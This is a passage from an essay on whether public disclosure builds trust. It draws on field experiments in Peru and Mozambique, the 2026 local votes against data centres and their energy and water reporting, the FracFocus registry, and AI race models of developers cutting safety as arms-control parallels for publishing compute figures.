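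The leaders' support for recalling the mayor did not change on average. It rose by 49 points in districts that had performed poorly, spending only 48% of their budgets, but did not change significantly where spending was at or above the median.

District records suggest that where a mayor had spent about half the budget, the workshops raised the probability of a protest by 54% and made a recall attempt more likely, but spending fell the following year. The size of that fall is unclear because the draft gives it as 59% in one passage and 14 percentage points in another. In the best-performing districts, spending rose by 7 points and protest became less likely. These estimates come from 23 randomly assigned districts, or 61 including those Sexton did not randomise, and are much less certain than the survey results.

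Sexton explains the difference with a theory taken from other political scientists. A mayor close to the standard that voters demand can keep the job by working a little harder. If voters become better informed and raise that standard, a weak mayor may see no realistic chance of meeting it and give up. Sexton concludes that a government needs the capacity to improve before pressure from citizens can make it do so.

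J-PAL's *Accountability and Transparency in the Mining Sector of Peru*, a summary by the research organisation that helped fund the study, says the programme increased civil unrest as well as attempts to recall mayors who performed poorly. Sexton's district data show no increase in protest on average, only where performance was poor, and his records count protests rather than injuries or damage. Peaceful protest is a legitimate way to object to a mayor who leaves school money unspent, but some protests in Peru have ended in deaths, including two in Piura in 2010.

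Opinions also spread further than knowledge. Leaders in villages that had no workshop but lay within 3 kilometres of one that did were 30 points more likely to support a recall than leaders further away, though they knew no more about how recalls or budgets worked. Their neighbours had apparently passed on their conclusions without the details. Something similar could easily happen with a developer's accounts, which most people will know only through other people's opinions of them.

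The two experiments differ in ways that help reconcile their results. The Mozambican campaign told people about money still to come, while the Peruvian workshops drew attention to money that officials had already failed to spend and to a meeting whose votes officials could ignore. The experiments also measured different outcomes, and a district can have more protest and less violence at the same time. Neither result is typical of research on informing voters. Sexton cites seven coordinated experiments, known as Metaketa I, in which information about politicians' performance had no effect on political behaviour on average.

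### Experiments on trust in government

Other experiments test more directly whether transparency raises trust. Grimmelikhuijsen, Porumbescu and colleagues (2013), in *A Cross-National Comparative Experiment on the Effect of Transparency*, ran three experiments in the Netherlands, with 381 students in total, and three in South Korea, with 279. Some students read government web pages, and a control group read nothing. The Dutch pages were about local air pollution and the Korean pages about identity theft. All the students then rated the government organisation's competence, benevolence and honesty on five-point scales.

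| What the students read | Netherlands | South Korea |
|---|---|---|
| A complete account of how officials reached a decision | No significant effect | Perceived competence fell by 0.93 points |
| A balanced account of a policy, including its drawbacks | No significant effect | Perceived competence fell by 0.4 points |

In a third experiment, Dutch students who read about bad policy results rated the government's competence lower than students who read about good results did. But the ratings from students who read about bad results did not differ significantly from those of students who read nothing.

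The Korean students who saw the decision process or the balanced account thought the government less capable, but not less honest or less caring. Grimmelikhuijsen and colleagues had expected a stronger negative reaction in South Korea, because its culture accepts greater inequality of power and people may expect more of those in charge. Seeing officials weigh options and admit drawbacks could disappoint people who had assumed the officials knew the answer. That is plausible, but the versions of the experiment in the two countries also differed in topic and level of government, so the experiment can't show that culture caused the difference. The students gave their ratings right after reading, and people who see such information regularly might get used to it.

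Later work is somewhat more favourable to transparency. *Can Sunlight Disperse Mistrust?* (Wang and Guan, 2023) combined 436 results from 49 studies and found that transparency had a small positive effect on trust in government, averaging 0.13. *Does public sector performance information impact stakeholders?*, a meta-analysis of 75 studies, also found positive effects on people's attitudes and behaviour. These effects tended to be stronger when a third party supplied the information and when the news was good.

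Knowing that they could obtain information does not seem to be enough to build people's trust. In *Latent transparency and trust in government*, Grimmelikhuijsen, Piotrowski and Van Ryzin ran two survey experiments in which some participants learned about their rights under freedom-of-information law. Learning about these rights left their trust in government agencies unchanged or slightly lower. A developer probably won't earn much goodwill just by making its reports available to anyone who looks for them.

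### When trust ought to fall

A calculation shows why honest disclosure can't be expected to raise trust in every developer that discloses. Suppose 60% of developers are reliable, and the public knows this but can't tell which ones. In any year, a reliable developer has a 10% chance of a serious security failure, and an unreliable one has a 50% chance. A law then requires every developer to report such failures.

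If a developer reports a failure, the chance that it is reliable falls to 23%:

(0.6 × 0.1) ÷ (0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.5) = 0.06 ÷ 0.26 = 23%

If it reports a year without one, the chance rises to 73%:

(0.6 × 0.9) ÷ (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5) = 0.54 ÷ 0.74 = 73%

About 26% of developers report a failure and 74% don't, so average trust across all of them is still 60%. Disclosure has shifted trust from some developers to others, which helps anyone deciding whom to rely on. A survey that measured only average trust in AI companies would show no effect.

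Average trust can rise if people were too suspicious to begin with, or if the duty to report makes developers more careful. It can also rise for a bad reason: reports leave out failures without the public realising, so every developer looks reliable. Once the public knows that failures are left out, a clean report is weaker evidence of reliability. For example, if unreliable developers hide half of their failures and so submit clean reports 75% of the time, a clean report raises the chance that a developer is reliable only to 64%. Independent checking therefore benefits honest developers as well as the public, because it makes a good record stronger evidence.

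The Living Library's *Does transparency lead to trust?* points out that it is sometimes better for citizens not to trust their governments. An experiment that applies O'Neill's distinction needs a separate measure of whether the institution deserves trust. Sexton had budget figures for this, and support for recall rose where spending was poorest. But attendance at the budget meetings fell most in the better-run districts, so the workshops did not improve every judgement.

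The Dutch and Korean experiments had no such measure. The Korean students might have seen real incompetence or mistaken ordinary disagreement and compromise for it. If they were mistaken, the fall in trust was an error that a clearer explanation could perhaps have prevented. It's impossible to tell from the ratings alone which happened, or whether a rise in trust would have been an improvement.

### From villages and students to company reports

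In all of these experiments, someone brought the information to people, either facilitators who travelled to villages or researchers who told students which page to read. The results are therefore best read as evidence of what information can do once people receive it. People have to seek out a company report themselves, and those who do mostly have a professional interest or a grievance.

Readers of company reports also have fewer options than the people in these experiments. Villagers in Piura could try to recall their mayor, and the Mozambican chiefs lived among the people who now knew about the gas, but a resident who dislikes what a developer reports can't vote out its chief executive. Sexton's result suggests that people who learn about a problem but find the formal channels useless may support protest instead, though that is an inference from village politics in one region.

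A deeper limitation is that these experiments varied what readers knew, while a disclosure law also changes what companies do. Electronics makers stopped buying Congolese minerals years before anyone could read their reports. An experiment that sent a developer's report to some towns but not others would miss a response like that, because all the towns would be dealing with a company that had already changed its conduct. To detect it, researchers would have to vary the duty to disclose, for example by randomly choosing some companies to start a year or two before others. Even this would probably give an uncertain answer, because there are so few frontier developers.

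Researchers could test the effects on readers much more easily. They could give some residents near a planned data centre the company's figures, give others the same figures with an auditor's confirmation, and invite others to a public meeting with someone who could answer questions. They could then measure what people understood, whether their trust matched the company's record, and whether objections led to negotiation, litigation or protest. The Mozambican results suggest that the meeting might matter as much as the figures.

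## Data centres: publishing energy and water use amid local opposition

Many Americans are already deciding whether to accept data centres near their homes, often without reliable figures for how much electricity and water the sites would use. In the midterm elections on 3 November 2026, voters in ten states considered 41 local measures on data centres and favoured new limits or requirements in 40 of them, according to the National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). Other trackers count about 45 measures.

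Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms* cites an NBC exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress. Because the question combined AI and data centres, the result can't separate worries about nearby data centres from worries about jobs or unsafe models. Polls about local construction are more useful here. In September, Quinnipiac University found that 72% of voters would oppose a new data centre in their community, according to Thornton and Ford in *Only one town out of dozens voted in favor of data centres*. An October poll by Ohio Northern University put opposition among Ohio adults at 55%. Keith Durkin, who directs the university's civics institute, told FOX 2 Detroit (*How data centers lost in the midterm elections*, 2026) that cities, suburbs and farming areas shared concerns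 about rising electricity bills, a strained grid and local control over zoning.

Only a few of the November measures were bans, though some headlines described them all that way. Urbana and Hubbard, both in Ohio, banned data centres outright, with 76% and 77% of the vote. Other places paused approvals for a set period, such as 180 days, or capped a project's electrical demand, typically at 25 megawatts. One Kansas measure imposes a ten-year ban on data centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). Towns need reliable figures for each site's electricity and water use to enforce limits like these.

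The opposition has stopped little construction so far. Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections* reports that more than 300 local bans have delayed only three projects, totalling 2.3 gigawatts, while 38 gigawatts should come online by 2027. State law often protects projects that already have approval. The National Law Review's analysis says that owners of existing data centres may be able to charge higher rents as new ones become harder to build, so some bans could benefit companies that built early.

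### What residents learn, and when

Only Harwood, North Dakota, a town of about 800, voted the other way. Applied Digital is building a large data centre there, and residents found out in September 2025, less than a month before construction began. The measure would have required public hearings before the town approved large industrial projects. The mayor and the chamber of commerce argued that it would drive away business and tax revenue, and about three-quarters of voters rejected it. Michael Swartz, who led the campaign for the measure, told Thornton and Ford that the town had worded it so unfavourably on the ballot that "even I would've voted no". Harwood is only one small town, but its vote suggests that people may accept a project they heard about very late if they expect to gain from it.

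Late notice is often deliberate. Developers ask local officials to sign nondisclosure agreements, which forbid the officials to tell the public about a deal. In Virginia, 25 of the 31 localities with an existing, approved or proposed data centre had signed one, according to research by Eric Bonds and Viktor Newby. The AI Now Institute's *Ban the Use of Nondisclosure Agreements in Economic Development* cites this research in arguing for a federal ban. Developers have a reasonable case for some secrecy, since landowners would raise their prices if they knew a technology company was buying, but that reason no longer applies once the company has an option on the land.

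The terms of a deal can stay hidden even longer. Tax revenue was the main argument for the project in Harwood, but a study by the watchdog group Good Jobs First found that 14 states do not disclose how much revenue they lose to data centre tax breaks (States Newsroom, *Many states don't report losses from data center tax breaks, study says*, 2026). Residents of those states can't easily tell whether a deal is a good one.

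### Where energy and water figures go now

The EU has the broadest reporting scheme in force. Under its Energy Efficiency Directive, every data centre of 500 kilowatts or more must report sustainability indicators to a central database. The database publishes only aggregate numbers, as Ebert, Gamazaychikov and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Global Landscape of Environmental AI Regulation*. Residents therefore can't use it to look up a nearby data centre.

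Ebert and colleagues want more reporting on individual models. Two sites can report the same emissions even if one runs efficient searches and the other runs reasoning models, which in one benchmark used 30 times as much energy on average as models without reasoning. A customer choosing between models would need to know that difference, but the energy figures that the EU's AI Act requires go to officials in confidence. A town, however, needs figures for the whole site, because the same substation and water supply serve the building whatever runs inside it.

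The United States has no comprehensive federal count of data centres' electricity use. Grist's *Data centers' electricity use is soaring* reports that a Harvard-led team had to estimate it from the locations and footprints of 403 very large data centres, and arrived at about 2% of the national total. The sites it found in Virginia used the equivalent of about 15% of the state's electricity sales. Dominion Energy, the state's largest electricity seller, has estimated that data centres bought 28% of the electricity its Virginia subsidiary sold last year. The two figures cover different areas, and the team left out smaller sites, but a utility clearly has meter data on much of the use that outsiders have to estimate.

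On 27 November 2026 the Energy Information Administration (EIA), the federal agency for energy statistics, proposed an annual survey of every data centre designed for at least 1 MW of computing equipment. Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) reports that the agency expects about 1,400 responses a year and would publish only aggregates. The notice does not specify whether answering would be compulsory, although the agency's head, Tristan Abbey, told two senators in the spring that he planned a mandatory survey, according to Sen. Elizabeth Warren's office (2026). The agency has reason to be careful, because in 2024 it halted a survey of cryptocurrency miners after two companies sued, according to CNA's *US will roll out pilot surveys to track energy use by data centers*.

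Even national totals could help residents indirectly. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Information is Power* (2026) argues that grid operators without good data have to plan for the worst case, which raises costs for everyone.

Texas has collected the local figures but is struggling to publish them. Its grid operator, ERCOT, sent more than 250 questions to data centre projects on the governor's orders, and 95% of the projects responded. ERCOT had promised to keep individual answers confidential, so it asked the developers of more than 400 projects for permission to publish their energy use, water use, noise levels and coordinates. By 3 December only six projects had indicated they were willing, according to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026). ERCOT then offered to publish each project's county instead of its coordinates. A state commissioner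 told developers that publishing would show they were good neighbours, but the state won't name those that refuse, so they lose very little by refusing.

| Scheme | Status in early December 2026 | Unit of reporting | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Energy Efficiency Directive | In force | Site of 500 kilowatts or more | Aggregates in the EU database |
| EU AI Act documentation | In force | Model | No energy figures |
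| EIA survey | Proposed for 2027 | Site of 1 MW or more | Aggregates |
| Texas audit | Nearly complete | Project | Aggregates, plus sites that volunteer |
| Senator Warner's bill | Introduced in July | Site of 25 MW or more | Each site's report |

None of these schemes would give the public a total for each AI developer. Data centre operators file the reports, so the electricity used for the computing that Anthropic rents from Amazon and Google would appear under other companies' names.

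States are also drafting rules. California's AB 1577, for example, would have the state's Energy Commission set up a reporting process for data centre owners, according to Caltech's *Annotated state legislation on data center reporting*.

### Senator Warner's bill

The *Data Center Tax Accountability and Disclosure Act of 2026*, which Mark Warner introduced in the U.S. Senate, would make far more information public. It covers sites that draw at least 25 MW, the same figure as many of the local caps. Operators would have to report each year on each site's monthly water and electricity use, water source, peak electrical demand, emissions, and hours on backup power. The Department of Energy and the Environmental Protection Agency would publish the reports on their websites.

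The bill has no exemption for trade secrets, though a data centre that also serves the federal government could withhold information for national security reasons. An operator that knowingly failed to report, or filed a false report, would face a fine of up to $100,000 a day. Ten days at the full rate would total $1 million, the maximum fine for violating California's frontier AI law.

Officials could also ask the electric utility and the water authority for their records and compare them with the operator's reports, much as EITI reconciles mining payments. If an operator reported 60,000 megawatt-hours for a month in which the utility had billed it for 73,000, officials would know which site and month to ask about. The method wouldn't work for a company's own gas turbines or wells, because nobody else meters them.

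The bill's main weakness is that disclosure comes late. A new site's first report, which contains estimates for its first year, is due 180 days before it starts operating. By then the council has approved the project and construction is probably well advanced. The bill overrides nondisclosure agreements that would block reports to federal agencies or to a participating state, but it doesn't free a mayor to tell residents about a project still under negotiation. It also doesn't require a site to report what it pays for electricity, who paid for the new power lines or how much noise it makes.

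A separate part of the bill would deny most AI data centres an accelerated tax deduction. The Tax Foundation, a think tank, argues that this could drive investment overseas and deprive towns of the jobs and tax revenue it brings.

### The registry for fracking chemicals

Collins proposes a voluntary alternative in *The Data Center Industry Needs Its Own FracFocus-Style Transparency Initiative*. His model is FracFocus, a public website where companies report the chemicals they use in each well for hydraulic fracturing, or fracking. Fracking companies pump water, sand and chemicals into a well to crack the rock and release oil or gas. Around 2010, people living near wells feared for their drinking water and often couldn't find out which chemicals the companies used. The Ground Water Protection Council and the Interstate Oil and Gas Compact Commission, two bodies made up of state officials,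 launched FracFocus in 2011.

FracFocus began with 37 companies and now has reports from more than 1,600, covering nearly 250,000 wells. Collins thinks companies were more willing to publish once their competitors did. They also had a political reason to join, since a voluntary registry helped them argue that stricter federal rules were unnecessary. But many states later made reporting compulsory, often through FracFocus, so the registry's growth is poor evidence of what companies will do voluntarily.

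A company could withhold an ingredient's identity by claiming it as a trade secret, and might then list only a general chemical family. States differed on who could test such a claim. Wyoming, which adopted its rule in 2010, made companies identify the ingredient to the regulator even when they withheld it from the public. Texas let the owners of the land around a well challenge the claim. California's 2013 law added notices to neighbours and groundwater monitoring.

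Collins's version, which he calls ComputeFocus, would publish each site's monthly electricity and water use, its type of cooling and its source of water. It would leave out chip counts, customers and anything that could help an attacker. Trade secrets should cause less trouble than they did in fracking, because a monthly water total reveals much less than a chemical recipe. Electricity use is more sensitive, since a rival could use it to estimate how much computing a site can do. FracFocus costs about $1 million a year to run, so the main obstacle is participation rather than expense. If Texas is any guide, a voluntary registry would open with very few sites.

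### Whether disclosure made fracking cleaner

The economists Pietro Bonetti, Christian Leuz and Giovanna Michelon studied the compulsory state rules in a 2023 working paper, *Internalizing Externalities*. States adopted the rules at different times, so the researchers could compare how water quality changed with and without them. Wastewater from fracked wells is very salty, so they used certain salts in rivers and streams as a sign that it had escaped.

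Concentrations of these salts fell after the rules took effect. Part of the improvement came from less drilling, but most came from companies polluting less for each unit of oil or gas, using fewer toxic chemicals and having fewer spills. States worried enough to require disclosure may also have tightened other drilling rules or inspections around the same time, so disclosure may not explain all of the improvement. Still, measured water quality is much stronger evidence than the perception scores in most studies of EITI.

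Bonetti and colleagues also found that disclosure enabled public pressure on the companies. A local newspaper can identify the worst operator in the county, and an environmental group can take the records to a regulator or a court. A data centre registry would also need organisations like these to use its data, but many small towns no longer have a newspaper.

They measured pollution, which can fall without opposition falling too. If companies cleaned up because critics had better information, a successful rule could increase protest, at least for a while. New York announced a ban on fracking in 2014, three years after FracFocus opened. Collins concedes that the registry didn't fully calm the public, and he cites no measurements for his claim that transparency builds trust. He also wants some protection for operators that act in good faith if their figures provoke opposition, so he evidently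 thinks this could happen.

Texas may soon allow a small comparison, because ERCOT plans to publish the volunteers' answers in January. If the volunteers' projects meet less resistance than others, publication will be only one possible reason, because companies with modest water use or friendly neighbours have the least to lose by volunteering. A better test would compare similar towns just above and below a compulsory reporting threshold, counting objections, lawsuits and cancelled projects before and after the rule took effect.

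Data centres also differ from wells in what their operators can change. A fracking company could often replace one chemical with another at little cost. A data centre can cut its water use by changing its cooling system, but Collins calls electricity "non-negotiable for running chips". Cooling that saves water often uses more electricity, so a rule requiring operators to publish only their water use would encourage them to put more strain on the grid. Warner and Collins avoid this problem by asking for both figures.

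### Bills, land and consent

If voters mainly object to their electricity bills, publishing a data centre's electricity use may not address their objection. Suppose a 100 MW data centre opens in an area where the utility serves 500,000 households. At full power it uses 876,000 megawatt-hours a year, as much as about 83,000 average American homes. Connecting it costs $200 million in new lines and substations. If the utility spreads that cost over all its households for 20 years, each pays $20 a year before interest. If the data centre pays instead, the households pay nothing, but the published electricity figure is the same.

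The industry says it already pays its full costs. Its trade group, the Data Center Coalition, released a review by the consultancy E3 that found no historical evidence that data centres had raised household bills under existing rates. The same review attributed to data centres about half of a recent rise in capacity prices on the grid that serves 13 eastern states and Washington, DC. Capacity prices are payments that keep power plants available. Broadband Breakfast's *Data Center Coalition's Josh Levi Manages a New Political Reality* (2026) reports both findings. They can both be true if the bills reviewed came before the rise, but residents worried about next year's bill will find the second more relevant.

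Congress has dealt with costs more directly. It approved the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act at the start of December, according to Blum (2026), in *Congress approves milestone legislation to super charge data center growth*. The Act requires federal regulators to make large data centres pay for their electricity and for the grid upgrades they need. Utilities would also have to report electricity sold to data centres separately, according to Edwards (2026), in *What BAAJA bill means for data centers*. The office of Senator Martin Heinrich, a sponsor, estimates that data centres could contribute about $55 billion to transmission over ten years, roughly $35 billion more than under current policy. Reporting electricity use has a clear purpose here, because regulators can't charge data centres their share without knowing how much they use.

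Other objections have little to do with cost or information. Someone who wants to preserve farmland may fully understand a project and still oppose it. Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) traces much of the national movement to Memphis, Tennessee, where Black-led groups challenged pollution and the lack of public oversight at a site owned by Elon Musk's company xAI. It describes them as demanding a real say in whether such sites get built. Citizens initiated more than half of the November measures, and some of these measures require officials to get public approval before a project goes ahead.

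I think concerns about bills and consent explain the opposition better than a lack of information does, though the polls don't test these explanations against each other. Residents who voted for a 25 MW cap wanted a limit, which a report would not have given them. Published figures become much more useful once a limit exists. A council could write the developer's forecast into the permit, so that a site approved for 20 MW and 50,000 gallons of water a day would need fresh consent to use more. Neighbours could then check the monthly reports against those limits.

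## Rival developers and states: when published figures calm or speed a race

Residents who dislike a data centre's water figures may protest, but a rival who sees a developer's computing figures might respond by building a data centre of its own. Anthropic's prospectus showed OpenAI and the Chinese government, as well as its intended readers, roughly how much computing power the company had ordered for years ahead. A competitor might react to those numbers by giving up, ordering more computing power, or cutting its safety tests short to finish sooner.

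### A race between two teams

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents a small mathematical model of the last of these dangers. In the model, several teams race to build the first very powerful AI, and the outcome depends on four quantities.

- Capability (c) is a team's skill at building AI. Chance sets it anywhere between 0 and a ceiling, µ, with every value equally likely.
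- Safety (s) is the team's own choice, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete ones.
- The score is c − s, and the highest score wins, so every bit of safety costs the same amount of speed.
- Enmity (e) runs from 0, when a team doesn't mind who succeeds, to 1, when a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Only the winning team's AI matters. It works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e and a disaster at 0. When µ is high, skill usually decides the race, so teams gain little by cutting corners on safety.

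If there are two teams, with e = 1 and µ = 2, each cares only about the chance that it wins and its AI works.

If neither team knows its own capability or its rival's, both take full precautions, and each has a 50% chance of a safe win. A team that cut its safety to 0.9 would win about 55% of the time, but its AI would work only nine times in ten, so its chance of a safe win would fall to 49%. Neither team gains by reducing safety, so there is no disaster.

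Now let each team learn its own capability but not its rival's. Suppose the rival always sets its safety at half its capability. Its score is then the other half, which could be anything between 0 and 1. A team with capability x and safety s beats that score with probability x − s, so its chance of a safe win is

s × (x − s)

This is largest when a team sets its safety level, s, to half its capability, x. If one team does this, the other's best response is to do the same, so neither gains by choosing a different level (a Nash equilibrium). A team with a capability of 1.5, for example, chooses a safety level of 0.75. Weak teams take the biggest risks, but they win only against teams that are even weaker.

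In the final case, both teams know both capabilities, say 1.5 and 1.3. If the stronger team kept its safety at 0.75, it would score 0.75, and the weaker team could win by cutting its own safety to 0.5. The stronger team therefore cuts its safety until it equals the gap in capability, 0.2. It then scores 1.3, which the weaker team could match only by dropping every precaution. Cutting the stronger team's safety from 0.75 to 0.2 raises the chance of disaster from 25% to 80%.

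| Capabilities | Gap | Disaster if each team knows only its own | Disaster if both teams know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 and 1.3 | 0.2 | 25% | 80% |
| 0.4 and 0.1 | 0.3 | 80% | 70% |
| 1.8 and 0.6 | 1.2 | 10% | 0% |

Publication helps in two of these three pairs, but it harms closely matched teams so much that the average over all possible pairs gets worse. In the sums below, x is the winner's capability and g is the gap. The first bracket is the chance of disaster, and the rest is how often that value of x or g occurs.

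Own capability only: ∫₀² (1 − x/2) × (x/2) dx = 1/3

Both capabilities: ∫₀¹ (1 − g) × (2 − g)/2 dg = 5/12

The risk rises from 33% to 42%. With five teams instead of two, it would be 67% under publication, because the top two are more likely to be close.

In the abstract of their 2013 report, Armstrong and colleagues present it as a general rule that danger grows as the teams know more, but their formulas include exceptions. When enmity and µ are both 0.5, publication lowers the risk from 78% to 67%, and they acknowledge that it can help when both are low. They also concede in a footnote that secrecy hinders trust, and therefore any agreement to slow down.

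### When a small lead is enough to win

In this model the higher score always wins, which makes a tiny lead worth a great deal of risk. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. Two states compete for a dangerous military technology, and the one that is ahead, after subtracting what it gives up for safety, wins with probability

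1 ÷ (1 + exp(−m × lead))

Here m is "decisiveness", or how reliably a lead turns into victory. A competitor with a lead of 0.2 wins 55% of the time when m is 1, 77% when m is 6 and 98% when m is 20.

Publication is safer than private knowledge unless decisiveness (m) is high. In the example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, publication is safer when m is below 6. Two closely matched states that can see each other have a strong reason to cut corners if the smallest advantage wins, but hardly any if luck will probably decide the race, so they restore their precautions quickly as m falls. States that can't see their rivals expect a wider gap on average, so a fall in m changes their odds less and they respond more slowly.

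Nobody can measure m directly for a real technology. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that it is high when a technology builds on an existing one and developers can forecast their progress. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in rival countries were still publishing their results on fission. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed enough for the American government to predict when it would have a bomb, and it spent heavily to build one.

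If AI developers can predict a model's performance from the computing used to train it, decisiveness may be high, and publishing compute totals would be most dangerous where they are most informative. Surprises such as o1, which gained much of its ability from a new training method, suggest that compute is a less reliable guide to performance. A rival that learns a developer used 10^26 operations would still have to guess how it used them.

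A wide gap between bitter enemies may not calm a race either. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues' summary, *Safety Not Guaranteed*, an earlier model of risky technology races, finds that a wider gap lowers the risk when enmity is low but raises it when enmity is high.

Both race models also assume that only the winner's precautions count, which fits AI poorly because several companies run powerful models at once. Emery-Xu and colleagues drop this assumption in an extension where the loser's tests can also cause a disaster. The states then take less care, since neither gets the full benefit of its own caution. This adds risk whatever the states know about each other, so disclosure alone would not remove it.

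### The case for reassurance

Scholars of war have more often seen ignorance as the danger. Suppose two states have 100 missiles each, and each believes the other has 150. Each builds 50 more, notices the other building, and raises its estimate again. A count that both believed would have prevented this. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that in models of races to stockpile existing weapons, better information about rivals tends to reduce the risk. They also quote Albert Einstein, who said that he would have "done nothing for the bomb" had he known that Germany would fail to build one.

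The "missile gap" is the obvious historical case. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of intercontinental missiles as early as 1959, and the United States rushed to build its own. In 1961, when it had 40, it learned that the Soviet Union had only 4.

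A credible count in 1958 might have slowed this build-up. But the United States had more than 1,000 such missiles by 1965, so it built nearly all of them after learning the true count. By then the programme presumably had budgets and supporters that no longer depended on the original fear. An AI developer that has signed a decade of computing contracts would be in a similar position if it learned that its rival was weaker than it had thought.

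Accurate information can also be bad news. The launch of Sputnik in October 1957 credibly showed Washington that it had underestimated Soviet progress. President Eisenhower gave the delayed American satellite programme priority, and the United States launched its first satellite four months later. South Africa, by contrast, had secretly built six nuclear weapons by 1990 without setting off a race. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate their model, so the cases don't test it, but they do cast doubt on the idea that openness always reassures.

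Governments often prefer secrecy even when openness would make both sides safer. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite work by Adam Meirowitz and Anne Sartori in which states hide their strength to negotiate better terms, even though this makes war more likely. It is also unclear how much slower arming would reduce the risk of war. Early statistical studies linked rapid arms build-ups to war, but later ones found the link only for some kinds of arms race.

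### What governments publish about military spending

Since the early 1980s the United Nations has invited its members to report their military spending every year, partly to build confidence of this kind. A standard form covers personnel, operations, procurement and research. Reporting is voluntary, and about 80 governments took part in the peak years of the early 2000s, but fewer than a quarter of the 193 members did in several years of the late 2010s.

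Nobody audits the military spending figures that states report. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimates China's military spending at well above the official defence budget, because that budget leaves out items such as the paramilitary police and some military research. A rival that doubts an official figure will rely on its own intelligence, which it would have used anyway.

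There is little evidence that these reports have calmed any particular rivalry. Even if the countries that report turned out to be more peaceful, that would not show that reporting made them so, because governments with friendly neighbours have the least to lose by reporting. AI developers' voluntary disclosure of training compute has had the same selection bias so far.

Europe has had a stronger arrangement in the Vienna Document, under which governments exchange details of their forces and can ask one another to explain unusual movements. Ukraine used it in February 2022 to ask about the Russian troops near its border. Russia did not explain, and invaded later that month. Satellite photographs had already made the troops' locations public, but no published count of soldiers could have revealed what Russia meant to do with them.

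### Proof and exposure

Verification would deal with doubtful figures, but states may be unable to agree on it. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that an arms agreement needs enough inspection to prove that each side is complying, but that the same inspection may reveal things a rival could use in an attack. If one state needs more inspection than the other can safely allow, they can't make a deal, even when both would like to spend less on weapons.

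In Iraq in the 1990s, UN inspectors needed access to sensitive sites to confirm that Saddam Hussein had given up his banned weapons. American officials later told reporters that US intelligence had used the inspections to spy on Iraq. Saddam may have had weapons to hide in the early years, but he also had good reason to think that full cooperation would help his enemies find him.

Suppose the United States and China agreed that neither would use more than 10^26 operations to train a single model. The total for a model already on the market would be the least sensitive figure to exchange, since it reveals little about where the chips are or what the developer will do next. But it would do little to prove compliance, because a state could accurately report every run in its known data centres and train a larger model elsewhere. A hidden cluster of 20,000 chips like those in the earlier worked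 example could perform about 2.5 × 10^26 operations in a year.

To rule that out, inspectors would need to know where all the large clusters are, but an attacker could use the same list to choose targets for bombing, sabotage or hacking. Declaring the biggest data centres reveals little, because they are visible from space and draw as much power as a city. Declaring smaller clusters would reveal more, because they are easier to hide, and inspectors would most need to ask about these.

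Spending plans are hard to verify, because a company can cancel an order and a government can sell its favoured developers cheap electricity or chips. They also describe the future, which is what a worried rival most wants to know about. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite a model by Muhammet Bas and Coe in which a strong state decides whether to attack a weaker one that is arming. The strong state's estimate of how soon the weapons will be ready predicts war better than the fact that the weaker state is arming. A published plan to triple computing capacity by a certain date gives a rival something close to that estimate.

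Much of this information is already public on the American side. The Chinese government can read Anthropic's commitments to its suppliers, while DeepSeek's best-known figure is the incomplete cost it gave for V3. An American developer that took that figure as the full cost would have thought DeepSeek far more efficient than the evidence justified. In the race models, this mistake is dangerous if it makes a comfortable lead look narrow.

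### Washington and Beijing in 2026

The United States and China agreed in September to hold talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for warning each other about incidents. Neither government's announcement, as quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), mentions compute or spending. The White House did not say which incidents would justify using the channel or what information each side would share, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026).

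In November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave more detail on the aims, saying he expected the two sides to compare methods of testing advanced models before release and to keep human judgement in command, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Trump and President Xi Jinping then met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed no major military operation should begin without human involvement. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this. According to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), published by the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, Xi called for joint work against AI's safety risks and for AI to stay under human control.

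None of these accounts includes an exchange of figures on training compute, clusters or spending. The two governments have chosen subjects on which they can cooperate without revealing how strong they are, which is roughly what one would expect from Coe and Vaynman's argument. The promise about military operations avoids the problem of inspection but leaves each side with no agreed way to check that the other is keeping it.

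Competition over computing power continued. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries' data centres. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that Bessent thought China was "probably many years behind" in building its own chips. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, sees a closer race in AI overall, with the United States ahead but China near enough to believe it can catch up.

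If McGuire is right, the two rivals are hostile and the gap between them is fairly small, which is the situation in which the race models give most cause for worry about publishing capabilities. If Bessent's view of chips holds for AI as a whole, accurate figures might persuade China that a race was hopeless, or lead it to take more risks. Uncertainty about the gap would also complicate a bargain. *The IAEA Solution* models a pact in which the weaker side gives up one technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When the rewards of being ahead are high, the size of the gap determines whether such a pact can prevent a race, so two governments would probably struggle to settle the terms unless they roughly agreed on that size.

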